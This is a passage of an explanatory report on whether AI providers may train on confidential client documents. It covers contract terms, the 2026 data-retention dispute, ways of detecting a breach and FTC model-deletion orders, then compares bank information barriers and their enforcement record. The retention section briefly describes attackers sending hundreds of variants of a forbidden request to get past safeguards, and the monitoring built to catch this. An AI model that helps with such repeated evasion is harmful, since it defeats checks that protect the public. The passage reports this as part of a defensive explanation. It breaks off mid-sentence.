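Since neither copyright nor data protection law covers the $42 bid, most of its legal protection comes from promises and duties of secrecy. The bank owes Alder a duty of secrecy. If the bank sends the memo to an outside AI provider, it also needs a promise from the provider. Alder has no contract with the provider, so it usually couldn't enforce that promise itself.

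### What providers promise

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content", which covers what a business customer's users put in and get back. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 more broadly bars the company from using such content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. On its privacy page for businesses, OpenAI makes a narrower promise, that it does not train its models on their data by default.

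A single employee can trigger an exception to a promise not to train. According to the business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down lets Anthropic keep the whole conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it. A junior banker who clicks thumbs up on a summary of the Alder memo could release the memo for training without asking anyone with authority over the bank's contracts. The bank's administrators can turn these buttons off.

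A customer can also choose to allow training. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Program, whose members let the company train on what they submit.

Consumers get weaker promises. OpenAI's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, allow OpenAI to use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services. Users can opt out of training, but if a safety system flags a conversation, Anthropic may still use it to train models for its safety team, according to the consumer version of the company's *Is my data used for model training?*. A safety system is unlikely to flag a takeover memo, though it might flag a question about how to hide trades.

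### What "train" leaves out

A provider can use a customer's data to improve a model without training on the text itself. The table compares a ban on training with a ban on developing or improving a service. Its readings of the two bans are plausible but not settled law.

| Use of the memo | Would a ban on training cover it? | Would a ban on developing or improving the service cover it? |
|---|---|---|
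| Fine-tuning a model on the memo | Yes | Yes |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, on a banker's corrections | Yes | Yes |
| Having another model write exercises based on the memo, then training on those | Arguably | Yes |
| Using the memo to decide which web pages to keep in the training data | Probably not | Yes |
| Testing several versions of a model on the memo and releasing the best one | Probably not | Yes |
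| Counting how many customers summarize deal memos | No | Only if the count guides changes to the service |

Testing versions of a model on confidential data reveals little about any one secret. Choosing among eight versions can pass on at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, too few to identify an arbitrary two-digit price. But a large set of a bank's valuation problems would help a developer see which version values companies best, and the bank's rivals could then buy that version.

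Besides restricting training on customers' content, Anthropic's terms treat that content as confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Using the content to test an unreleased model, or to filter that model's training data, would be hard to justify on either ground. A customer in a dispute therefore has reason to rely on the confidentiality clause as well as the training restriction.

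Product analytics are harder to classify. A July 2026 copy of OpenAI's business privacy text, archived by ConductAtlas, lets the company run customers' data through automated classifiers, partly "to better understand how our services are used". OpenAI treats the resulting labels as metadata that contain none of the customers' data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that Anthropic also collects usage data, which Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymizes. The article also reports that this metadata is not used for training. But if the labels showed that bankers keep correcting the model's valuations of hospital chains, the developer could hire former bankers to write better examples and improve the product without training on any customer's text.

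Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader form of this complaint in July 2026. He warned that models learn from "exhaust", meaning prompts, tool use and especially users' corrections (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Nadella says you pay for AI twice* points out that Microsoft put billions into OpenAI and is also selling a solution. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong about how models learn, but he was describing a risk rather than a known breach.

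### Duties that exist without the provider's promise

US trade secret law protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so the provider's promise matters even if the bank never sues over it. If the bank routinely uploaded client files to a service that could train on them, a rival accused of stealing a secret could argue that the bank had not guarded it. One upload by a careless employee would probably not destroy the protection, because the measures don't have to be perfect.

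When companies exchange confidential documents in a lawsuit, the judge usually issues a protective order that limits who may see the documents, allows their use only for that case, and requires everyone to return or destroy them afterwards. Training a general model on them would break all three rules. In *Morgan v. V2X* (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado barred the parties from putting confidential material into an AI service unless its provider had agreed by contract not to train on it. A judge can punish a law firm that ignores such an order, but the AI provider never signed it and may not know about it.

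Lawyers also have a professional duty of confidentiality, which the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies to generative AI. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a "self-learning" tool, meaning one that may learn from what users enter, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion also warns that the tool could reveal one client's information to colleagues whom the firm has screened off from that client's case. It therefore relies on much the same distinction between training and run-time use as the providers' contracts do. It tells lawyers to read the provider's terms, or consult someone who has, to find out whether a tool may learn from what they enter.

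In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect material a criminal defendant had prepared with Claude. One of several reasons was that Anthropic's consumer privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others.

### Whether weights are like an employee's memory

Some confidentiality agreements contain a residuals clause, which lets the recipient's staff use whatever they remember unaided from the other side's information. Companies accept these clauses because an engineer who has read a partner's plans can't forget them on request. A provider might claim the same freedom for its models, since their weights don't store the confidential documents as files and mostly hold general patterns.

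Model weights are a poor match for an engineer's memory. These clauses usually refer to people's memory, and weights are a stored file. More importantly, a provider can choose whether to train, unlike an engineer, who can't help remembering. A provider can also copy the weights and serve millions of customers with them, while an engineer works for one employer at a time. The confidentiality clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's business terms contain no such permission, so a provider that wanted one would have to negotiate it.

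The provider's argument is stronger when the model has gained only general skill from training, since former employees may also keep the general skill they gained at work. That comparison is reasonable for a model that was trained on one memo among trillions of tokens and can't reproduce it, but not for a model that can reproduce most of a novel.

A doctrine called inevitable disclosure takes the opposite approach to a residuals clause. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a manager named William Redmond knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans for the coming year and was leaving to work on the rival drinks Gatorade and Snapple. Although nobody had caught him taking documents, a US appeals court thought he would inevitably rely on what he knew unless he had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It upheld an order that kept him out of the new job for about five months, partly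 because the trial judge had doubted his honesty.

Many courts have been wary of this doctrine because it can stop people from earning a living. California's courts reject it, and the federal trade secret statute forbids judges to restrict someone's employment merely because of what that person knows. This objection does not apply to a model, which has no livelihood to protect, so Alder could argue that a model trained on its memo should not be used to advise Birch's other bidders.

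Redmond plainly knew PepsiCo's plans, but Alder would have to show that the model had learned something from the memo. That would be hard, because one exposure to a document in pretraining usually leaves nothing that can be recovered from the model. The remedies for a model and for a person's memory also differ. A court could only wait for Redmond's knowledge to go out of date, but it can order a company to destroy a model.

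### The 2026 dispute over retention

Zero data retention strengthens a promise not to train, because a provider can't later train on text it no longer has. Customers objected strongly to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule of June 2026.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company stores conversations. Attackers may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. If each has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%, and a filter that judges each request alone can't detect the connection between them. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automatic system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that they can't alter records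 each access.

The contract is looser than this explanation. Its clause on these models lets Anthropic retain and review customers' text without stating for how long, and it overrides earlier promises of zero data retention. The 30-day limit appears in help pages, one of which, Anthropic's *Covered Models*, gives 30 days as a minimum. But the clause does not give permission to train, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* denies that training was ever the aim, stating that the company "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will".

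Many customers were not reassured. A consultant quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) said companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models. Nvidia reportedly sent sensitive work to its own models instead, and Booz Allen stopped using Anthropic's models for proprietary cybersecurity work.

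On August 19, OpenAI reaffirmed its promises to business customers about zero data retention and training, including for its most advanced models. It also explained how its new monitoring system, Private Safety Processing, is meant to work. The customer's text stays on computers the customer controls, software automatically looks for patterns across related requests, and OpenAI receives only a signal giving the type and severity of a problem. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material because the law requires it to report them.

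Anthropic then announced a similar design. Its monitoring software will analyze logs in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys, and send warnings to the customer. The company had consulted a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. If the software flagged a session about the Alder memo, a bank employee already cleared to see the memo could be the one to open the session.

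In November, Anthropic's retention rule was still the default for six models. Eligible customers could use three of them with zero data retention until the new system was ready, but Anthropic could withdraw that option. News reports that Anthropic had dropped the rule were therefore only partly right.

Customers won these concessions in under three months without going to court, so the threat of losing business is probably a stronger restraint on providers than any clause in the contract. But customers could react only because Anthropic had announced the rule, and they would have no such notice if a provider secretly trained on their files.

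### Detecting and proving a breach

To hold a provider to its promise, the bank has to suspect a breach and then prove that its data was used in training. To recover its losses, it also has to show that the training caused them. The bank often needs luck even to suspect a breach, such as noticing that a model gives a suspiciously good answer. The complaints by Buckmaster and Thom showed that a resemblance can raise suspicion without proving a breach, and statistical tests can seldom establish whether a single document was used in training. Four other kinds of evidence could help.

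**Data-lineage records** list what went into each training run, where it came from, and which permissions applied. If they are complete, they can prove whether the memo was used. They can also help with causation by showing whether the $42 appeared in any other training document. But the developer keeps the records and could alter them. To make later tampering detectable, it could compute a fingerprint of each dataset (a short code that changes if any character is altered) and deposit it with an outsider before training. That still wouldn't prove that the training run used no other data.

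Outsiders see very little of this information. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, gave OpenAI a zero on both disclosing which usage data it trained on and naming any third party with direct access to the training data.

**Outside audits** usually examine procedures. OpenAI will give a business customer its latest independent audit report on request, up to once a year. The report covers the company's security policies and controls. Such an audit can reveal that a provider has no working barrier between customer logs and training data, but it can easily miss a small leak. If 10 of a million customer records had entered a training set, an auditor who checked 1,000 of the million at random would have about a 1% chance of finding even one of the 10.

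Whistleblowers are the most likely people to reveal a deliberate breach, because engineers know which datasets they load. They might also be able to prove it with internal documents. US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but an engineer may not know whether a broken contract counts as one. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also doesn't pay rewards like those the Securities and Exchange Commission offers for tips about securities fraud.

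**Confidential computing** aims to prevent a breach. The Canadian company Cohere began offering it in September 2026 for models that each customer runs separately. The customer's request stays encrypted until it reaches a protected area of the processor, where neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read the memory. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed report of which software and security settings are running, which the customer can compare with the approved versions. Cohere says every answer comes with such a report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the check happens on each request or only when the system starts.

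A matching attestation report proves that the approved software is running, but not that the software is harmless. If the approved version saved a copy of each request, the report would still match. Cohere plans to publish its code so that auditors can check for this. Even then, attestation covers only the sessions that pass through the protected system. It can't show that the provider never obtained a confidential memo through a banker's personal account.

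| Evidence | Can it raise suspicion? | Can it prove whether the memo entered training? | Can it show that training caused the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-lineage records | Yes, if someone searches them | Yes, if they are complete | Partly |
| Yearly security audit | Mainly for widespread failures | Rarely | No |
| Whistleblower | Yes | Sometimes, with documents | Rarely |
| Attestation at run time | Yes, if the software doesn't match | Only that protected sessions were not the source | No |

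### What the bank could recover

Suppose a provider trains on the memo, the bid leaks, and Alder has to pay $3 more for each of Birch's 50 million shares, a loss of $150 million. Suppose also that Alder recovers this from the bank, which had been paying the provider $2 million a year. The bank could probably recover very little of it from the provider under their contract. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and limit damages to the fees of the previous 12 months.

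OpenAI's agreement allows claims for indirect losses after a breach of confidentiality, but it has the same 12-month limit on the total. The limit does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct. If a manager secretly chose to train on bank files, OpenAI might therefore be liable for the full loss, while an engineer's ordinary mistake would cost it at most $2 million. Anthropic's limit has no such exception, but it applies only as far as the law allows, and courts often refuse to enforce such limits for deliberate wrongs.

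Both companies send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so when one customer wins, the others may not find out. The bank could still ask a court to order the provider to stop using the data, but in a takeover the order would probably come after the bid was public. An order would be more useful to the manufacturer whose failure records were used to train a competitor's system.

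### Orders to delete models

The FTC has required several companies that misused people's data to delete the models they built with it, a remedy that most contracts don't provide.

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception to profile voters | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
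| Everalbum | 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition and keeping photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, face data used without consent, and models built with users' photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collecting children's data through a diet app without proper parental consent | The data, and models built with it |
| Rite Aid | 2023 | Using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images, and models built with them |

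The Everalbum order gave the company 90 days to delete its models and required a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. A company that violates such an order can face civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

There is little public evidence that companies complied. Companies send the FTC a sworn statement, and outsiders can't inspect their computers. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, said it had released a new face recognition model in September 2020 that used none of the app's data. If so, it had replaced its product before the FTC announced the settlement, and the order did it little harm. Cambridge Analytica had already gone bankrupt when the FTC issued the order against it.

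In January 2024, the FTC warned that AI providers could face the same remedy if they broke promises not to train on customers' data. But none of the four orders involved a large general model. Deleting one, perhaps over a few hundred misused files, could waste an enormous training run and cut off millions of users who had done nothing wrong. A regulator would be tempted to accept unlearning or an output filter instead, and either could leave the files' influence in the weights.

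## How information barriers in finance work and how well they have held

A customer who suspects an AI provider of breaking a promise not to train on its files has to find out what happened and prove it. US securities regulators have an easier job with banks that hold inside information, because they can inspect a bank's safeguards and penalize it for weak ones even if nobody has misused the information. Banks have worked under this rule since 1988, and under looser ones for decades before that, so their barriers have a long record.

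### Advising and trading under one roof

The bank that advises Alder also employs traders who buy and sell shares for the bank's own profit, analysts who recommend shares to customers, and brokers who take customers' orders. All of them could use the news that Alder will bid $42 a share for Birch. If Birch shares cost $30 today, a trader could buy 100,000 of them, sell at $41 once the bid was public, and make $1.1 million at the expense of the people who sold too early.

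The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, so the bank might have to stop trading in Birch as soon as its merger team received the memo. But if it suddenly stopped, other traders would notice, and some would guess why. An information barrier (called a Chinese wall in older documents) keeps the memo's contents from the bank's traders so that they can continue trading in Birch. Bankers who routinely handle secrets work on the "private side" of the barrier, and traders, brokers and research analysts work on the "public side".

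Banks also have a legal reason to build information barriers. *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990), a staff review by the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes Rule 14e-3, a 1980 rule on tender offers. In a tender offer, a buyer offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. The rule forbids people with inside information about the offer from trading in the shares. A firm has a defense if the people who chose its trades did not know the information and the firm had reasonable procedures to keep it from them. So if Alder makes a tender offer for Birch and the barrier is sound, the bank can legally trade in Birch while its merger team holds the memo.

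According to the Los Angeles Times' *Insider Scandals Reveal Cracks in ‘Chinese Wall’*, Wall Street firms had barriers long before that rule, starting in the 1930s, when the SEC narrowly recommended that Congress let the same firm trade securities and arrange deals. In 1968 Merrill Lynch settled SEC charges that its underwriting staff had passed bad news about Douglas Aircraft's earnings to favored investors, and agreed to adopt written rules against this. Such rules did not prevent the scandals of the 1980s. Martin Siegel, a merger specialist at Kidder, Peabody, pleaded guilty to accepting a tip from a trader at another firm and passing it to his own firm's arbitrage department, which speculated in the shares of takeover targets.

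### What US law requires

Congress passed a tougher law in 1988. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act (15 U.S.C. § 78o) requires every registered broker or dealer to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent the firm or its staff from misusing MNPI. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act (15 U.S.C. § 80b–4a) imposes the same duty on investment advisers, such as fund managers. Under both sections, the procedures must take into account the nature of the firm's business, so a bank that advises on takeovers needs stronger controls than a broker that sells only mutual funds.

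A leak is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a firm to violate section 15(g). If the Alder memo spends a year in a folder that every trader can open, the bank has probably violated the section even if no trader ever opens the memo. If the bank runs its barrier well but a banker tells a friend about the bid over dinner, the banker has broken the law but the bank may not have.

When poor procedures contribute substantially to an employee's insider trading, the firm risks a larger penalty. The 1988 law set the maximum at $1 million or three times the profit, whichever is greater. The bank whose trader made $1.1 million on Birch could have to pay up to $3.3 million.

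"Reasonably designed" is a vague standard. The SEC's staff decided in 1990 that an adequate barrier needs "substantial control" over communication between departments. The GAO's *Chinese Wall Standards*, a 1991 report by Congress's audit office, noted that the staff had not specified what this would involve. The SEC left the details to the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which issued a joint memo, the NYSE's *Chinese Wall Policies and Procedures* (1991). Courts have added little since. In a recent case against the trading firm Virtu, both sides agreed that no earlier decisions directly addressed section 15(g), according to the National Law Review.

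### The control room and its lists

When the merger team starts work on Alder's bid, it should tell the control room, a small compliance group that keeps track of the secrets the bank holds. SIFMA's *Protecting Firm and Client Information*, a briefing from the US securities industry's main trade group, describes it as the collecting point for possible inside information from across the firm. The control room then decides whether to put Birch on one of its lists. The SEC's 1990 review describes three kinds of list.

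| List | Who normally sees it | What happens to trading in the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Watch list | Compliance staff, the head of investment banking and a few senior managers | Most trading continues, and compliance reviews it |
| Restricted list | Everyone at the firm | The firm and its employees stop trading, and brokers stop recommending the shares |
| Rumor list | Compliance staff | Compliance reviews past trades, even if another bank is handling the deal |

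Birch would go on the watch list first. Some firms waited to list a company until a client had signed an engagement letter, but the SEC's staff pointed out that bankers often have confidential information well before then. Birch would move to the restricted list only when the bid was about to become public. This list was not secret. At most firms in 1990, an "R" appeared on brokers' screens beside the name of each company on it.

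The watch list works only while the traders don't know what is on it. Most firms let ordinary employees keep buying watch-list shares, since a ban would have revealed the list. A few regional firms cancelled such purchases without giving a reason, and the SEC's staff thought the cancellation itself was probably a clear tip.

The same difficulty affects the bank's own trading. Market makers, who offer to buy and sell a share throughout the day, usually carried on, because withdrawing would have been an obvious signal. Arbitrage desks were a harder case, since betting on takeovers is their business. Some firms froze these desks' trading in watch-list shares, some gave them one chance to sell their existing holdings, and one New York firm let them continue under close monitoring. The SEC's staff considered a freeze the prudent choice. But a freeze is better at protecting the bank from suspicion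 than at keeping the secret, because a desk that suddenly can't trade Birch shares has learned something about Birch.

### Over the wall and above it

The merger team may need help from the public side. For example, it may want to ask the bank's research analyst how a new competitor will affect Birch's sales. A banker could ask without giving the reason, but the SEC's staff found that this routinely failed, because an analyst who had heard takeover rumors could work out the reason when the merger department called.

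The bank can instead bring the analyst "over the wall". Compliance approves and records the move, the banker reveals the secret, and the analyst counts as private-side staff until the deal is made public or abandoned. But in 1990, some investment banking departments decided this on their own and told compliance afterwards. At other firms, compliance had no role or kept no record. If Birch shares then rose before the bid, such a firm couldn't list who had known about the bid.

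Most firms delayed or withdrew a research report if they knew from confidential information that it was wrong. Larger firms could explain a delay by telling the analyst that the compliance reviewer was busy with more urgent work. Two firms let analysts publish recommendations that the firm knew were mistaken, because stopping them would have carried information across the barrier. Maintaining the barrier in this way could cause customers who followed the recommendations to lose money.

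Some executives are "above the wall", meaning that they oversee units on both sides of it. The chief executive may need to know about the Alder bid and also supervise the trading business, and doors and passwords cannot stop one person from carrying knowledge between the two roles. Firms usually restrict what such executives may do, for example by keeping them out of decisions about trading in Birch. In the review that the SEC (2012) published, examiners found that senior executives at some firms had inside information from one unit while overseeing another that could profit from it, with few if any restrictions or checks.

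### Locked files and trade reviews

Every firm in the 1990 review physically separated its departments, restricted access to files and computers, and used code names for sensitive projects. The Alder memo might use only the name "Project Hazel" and be stored in a folder that only eight named people can open. Some firms in the 2012 review also recorded which employees opened confidential files and checked that key cards worked only for people with a reason to enter.

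Printers, computer staff and lawyers need access to confidential information too. SIFMA's briefing bases access on a "need to know", a standard it describes as somewhat amorphous and dependent on common sense. Its examples of people who might qualify include operations, legal, human resources, risk, finance and tax staff, as well as employees who compile business statistics. Confidential information can therefore easily spread from eight bankers to 40 people without anyone breaking a rule.

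Trade surveillance is meant to catch what the other controls miss. When Birch goes on the watch list, compliance reviews recent trading, going back 5 to 30 business days at the firms the SEC's staff visited. It then checks new trades the day after they are made. A trader could also profit from a bid without trading Birch shares, so by 2012 some firms had extended these reviews to bond options, loans and credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults.

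Most trades that surveillance picks up are innocent. Suppose the bank has 20,000 employees and one in 1,000 happens to buy Birch shares in the month before the bid. Compliance then has about 20 honest purchases to review, and perhaps one dishonest one. In 1990 firms generally questioned an employee's trade only if they saw a pattern or an obvious link to someone with inside information. That keeps the workload down, but an employee who trades once, on a tip from a friend with no visible connection to the deal, will probably escape notice.

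### What inspectors found

SEC staff visited six large New York firms in 1987 and had concerns about the barrier at every one. For the 1990 review, they asked 54 firms for their written procedures and visited 23. They noted improvements at the big New York firms and called the systems in general "well conceived and conscientiously executed", so they saw no need for new SEC rules.

The staff were much less happy with the records. Most firms didn't keep adequate notes of communication between departments, and firms didn't document their daily trading reviews. At some smaller firms, the written procedures were little more than a statement that information was confidential. The staff warned that it would be extremely difficult to judge whether a barrier was adequate without records, so their favorable overall verdict is harder to rely on.

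The 2012 review covered 19 firms. The SEC examined six of the largest, and the NYSE or its successor as regulator, FINRA, examined the other 13, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers*. By then, according to the passages SIFMA quotes, firms had mostly dealt with the concerns from 1990. They trained staff more formally, kept better records of who had crossed the information barrier, and gave compliance a bigger role in the watch list.

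Examiners still found a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between people who held inside information and people in sales and trading who could profit from it. Some firms also had no controls for inside information that came from outside investment banking, for example through an employee who sat on another company's board or on a bankruptcy committee. Examiners in both reviews looked for weaknesses in procedures and did not estimate how often inside information got past the barriers.

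### Leaks and weak controls in the enforcement record

The largest case about the separation of banking and research mainly concerned pressure on analysts rather than inside information. In April 2003, ten big Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges by the SEC, the stock exchanges' regulators and New York's attorney general. Their analysts had published flattering research to help the firms win or keep banking business. No watch list would have caught this, because what reached the analysts was the bankers' wish for good reviews. The settlement separated the management of banking and research, barred firms from paying analysts according to banking revenue, and required a chaperone for many conversations between analysts and bankers.

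Goldman Sachs, one of the ten, faced another research case in 2012 over weekly "huddles" between its analysts and traders. The SEC objected to the firm's controls, saying it had no clear rule about what analysts could tell traders and had not monitored the meetings properly.

Information did get out in several later cases, which are listed in the table below. The descriptions of cases from 2014 to 2018 come from SIFMA, and the rest come from SEC announcements.

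| Case | What the SEC alleged or found | Did information leak? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo Advisors, 2014 | A broker learned of a takeover of Burger King from a customer, traded and tipped others | Yes, but it came from a customer | $5 million penalty |
| Deutsche Bank Securities, 2016 | Analysts gave some customers trading ideas that contradicted their published ratings | Yes, to customers | $9 million penalty |
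| Mizuho Securities USA, 2018 | One desk told another when companies would buy back their own shares, and the second told customers | Yes, inside the firm and then outside | $1.25 million penalty |
| Morgan Stanley, 2024 | Staff told selected investors about large share sales in advance | Yes, to outside investors | More than $249 million |
| Virtu Americas, 2023–2025 | Traders could open a database of customers' trades | Unknown | $2.5 million penalty |
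| Silver Point Capital, 2024–2025 | A consultant with inside information spoke to traders without involving compliance | Not established | SEC dropped the case |

The Wells Fargo case is the closest to a failure of surveillance alone. Compliance staff reviewed the broker's purchases after the takeover became public. They could see that he had traded within ten days of the announcement and worked in the same city as Burger King, yet they closed the review without further inquiry. Such reviews were as much as ten months behind, and the firm kept no records of those that ended in "no findings".

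The Morgan Stanley case involved block trades, which are private sales of very large numbers of shares. A large shareholder would ask the bank to bid for its shares and keep the planned sale confidential. According to the SEC (2024), from at least June 2018 to August 2021 the head of the desk that handled these sales and a subordinate told selected investors about them in advance. The investors borrowed shares and sold them before the block trade. If the bank then bought the block, they took part of it to replace the shares they had borrowed. These ready buyers reduced the bank's risk. A barrier between departments doesn't prevent leaks like these, in which the people entrusted with a secret disclose it because doing so helps the business.

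The SEC also found that Morgan Stanley had not enforced the barrier between this desk and a trading division on the public side. The bank therefore couldn't properly check whether the division's trades during the sale talks had relied on what the desk knew. It is well established that information leaked to outside investors, but not that the bank's own traders misused it.

Virtu Americas had the same problem on a larger scale. It executed trades for big investors and also traded for its own profit. The SEC (2023) alleged that for about 15 months from January 2018, practically anyone at the firm could open a database of customers' completed trades with two sets of widely shared usernames and passwords. A trader who saw that a pension fund had been buying one company's shares all day could guess that it would buy more the next day, and buy the shares first. The SEC alleged only that such trading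 was possible.

In December 2025 Virtu agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a court order not to violate section 15(g) (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025). It neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The SEC dropped its other claims, including that Virtu had misled customers about the barrier. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that the SEC did not find any improper trading. But according to Investment Executive, the SEC had alleged that Virtu didn't track who opened the data, so no one could tell whether traders had used it. Without such records, the lack of proven misuse is poor evidence that the barrier held.

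Smaller lapses can also lead to a penalty. The brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott paid $850,000 over deficient controls, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *SEC Sanctions Broker for Failure to Maintain and Enforce Insider Trading Policies*. Among other things, it had not adequately monitored trading in companies on its watch list and had let people who did not work in compliance chaperone meetings between bankers and analysts.

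The SEC does not always succeed with a case about controls, and it moved to dismiss its own case against Silver Point, a hedge fund manager. The firm had a consultant on a committee of investors that held Puerto Rico's defaulted bonds. In *Silver Point Capital, L.P* (2024), filed after the consultant had died, the SEC alleged that he spoke at length with the firm's traders while he had inside information from confidential talks and the firm was still buying the bonds. The SEC claimed that this created a substantial risk of misuse. Silver Point replied that a four-year investigation and 350,000 documents had produced no evidence that he shared the information, according to Hedgeweek's *SEC moves to dismiss Silver Point lawsuit*.

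The SEC announced the dismissal in April 2025 and can't bring the case again, as the law firm Seward & Kissel explains in *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Action against Hedge Fund Manager over Safeguarding Confidential Information*. Dean and Burton (2025), in *Why A Rare SEC Dismissal May Not Reflect A New Approach*, argue that the dismissal doesn't necessarily mean lighter enforcement in future. The Virtu judgment eight months later partly supports this view, although the SEC gave up most of that case too.

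Cases from 2026 involve leaks that a bank's own barrier would not have stopped. The SEC charged 21 people over an alleged decade-long scheme to trade on information taken from several global law firms, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup May 2026* (2026). Alder's lawyers would also know the $42 price, so it could leak through them even if the bank's barrier were perfect. In another case, a former associate of an advisory firm agreed to pay about $143,000 to settle insider trading allegations. The firm had confidentiality agreements, a written ban on insider trading, and a process for staff to attest to their conduct, according to InvestmentNews' *Ex-adviser associate settles SEC insider trading case, pays $143,000*.

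### Looking for leaks in trading data

Economists have tried to detect leaks that nobody reported. They can't see conversations, so they look for suspiciously well-timed trades by people connected to a secret. The simplest version of the calculation compares the connected bank with others:

estimated leak = (connected bank's purchases before the news − its usual purchases) − (other banks' purchases before the news − their usual purchases)

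Suppose traders at Alder's bank buy 50,000 more Birch shares than usual in the two weeks before the bid, and traders at similar banks buy 40,000 more because of rumors in the press. The estimate is the difference, 10,000 shares. A single deal isn't proof, since traders have many reasons to buy, but chance becomes an unlikely explanation if a similar difference appears across hundreds of deals.

Three studies found signs of leakage, all involving loans. A company that borrows has to show lenders its forecasts and may have to warn them of trouble early. In *Information Flows within Financial Conglomerates* (2008), Massimo Massa and Zahid Rehman compared mutual funds' shareholdings with loans by banks in the same financial group. The funds increased their holdings in companies that had borrowed from their sister bank, and these investments performed well.

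In *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information* (2011), Victoria Ivashina and Zheng Sun studied investment managers that held both a company's loans and its shares. Some had taken part in renegotiating a loan and so had probably received private information. When those managers later traded the borrower's shares, their trades beat other managers' trades by about 5.4% a year, or about $135,000 on a $10 million position held for three months.

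Rainer Haselmann, Christian Leuz and Sebastian Schreiber had better data for *Know Your Customer*. They combined German supervisors' records of individual trades with a register of bank loans, so they could see when a bank traded for its own account in the shares of a company it lent to. In the two weeks before good news about a borrower, its lenders built up positions that would gain from the news. Before bad news they did the opposite, and in both cases they reversed the trades soon after the announcement. The pattern also appeared before unscheduled events, when traders could not simply have been preparing for a known date.

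John Griffin, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu came to the opposite conclusion in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (2012). They used records of which brokerage firm handled each trade in Nasdaq-listed US shares to check whether investment banks or their clients traded profitably ahead of news about companies the bank was connected to, for example as a takeover adviser, underwriter or lender. They found little evidence of this, and suggested that institutions are reluctant to use inside information that comes through such well-documented channels.

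### Why the studies disagree

The studies looked at different secrets and different people. Regulators examine news such as takeover bids most closely, and a trader who buys Birch just before one can expect to be questioned. Information about a loan may arrive in small pieces over months, and a fund manager who uses it to make small changes to a portfolio attracts less attention. Both sets of results could therefore be right, if banks are fairly good at keeping takeover secrets and worse at keeping their borrowers' secrets.

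The studies also use different data. Massa and Rehman, like Ivashina and Sun, relied on periodic reports of holdings, which do not show the exact day of each purchase. Griffin and his co-authors had much more detailed data on trades, but an insider at one bank can place an order through another, and their method would attribute that trade to the wrong bank. Haselmann and his co-authors avoided this problem by using records of the banks' own trades, but their results come from Germany and may not apply to American banks.

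Trades can be well timed without a leak. A bank may lend to a company because the company is well run, and a fund in the same group may buy its shares for the same reason. That is a serious objection to Massa and Rehman's result. It is much less convincing against the German evidence from Haselmann and his co-authors, because a good general opinion of a company wouldn't lead a bank to sell before bad news and buy back afterwards. They also found that expertise in an industry or a particular company could not explain the pattern. Their study provides the strongest evidence that information gets from lenders to traders.

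A negative result can't exclude rare leaks. Suppose a secret escapes in one takeover out of 100, and the traders who hear it buy an extra 50,000 shares. Averaged over all the deals, that is only 500 shares each. If ordinary purchases vary by about 40,000 shares from deal to deal, a study of 1,000 deals could measure the average only to within about 40,000/√1,000 ≈ 1,265 shares. It would probably miss the ten leaks, even though each could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars to the traders. Griffin and his co-authors have good evidence against widespread trading on takeover secrets in the firms and years they studied, but Alder has only one bid to lose and might still worry about a rare leak.

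### Why counting cases does not give a leakage rate

It is tempting to count enforcement cases instead. Banks handle thousands of secrets a year and regulators bring only a handful of cases against firms over their barriers, which could suggest that leaks are very rare. But a leak becomes a case only if somebody notices it and the regulator decides to act. If N is the number of secrets and r the share that leak, then

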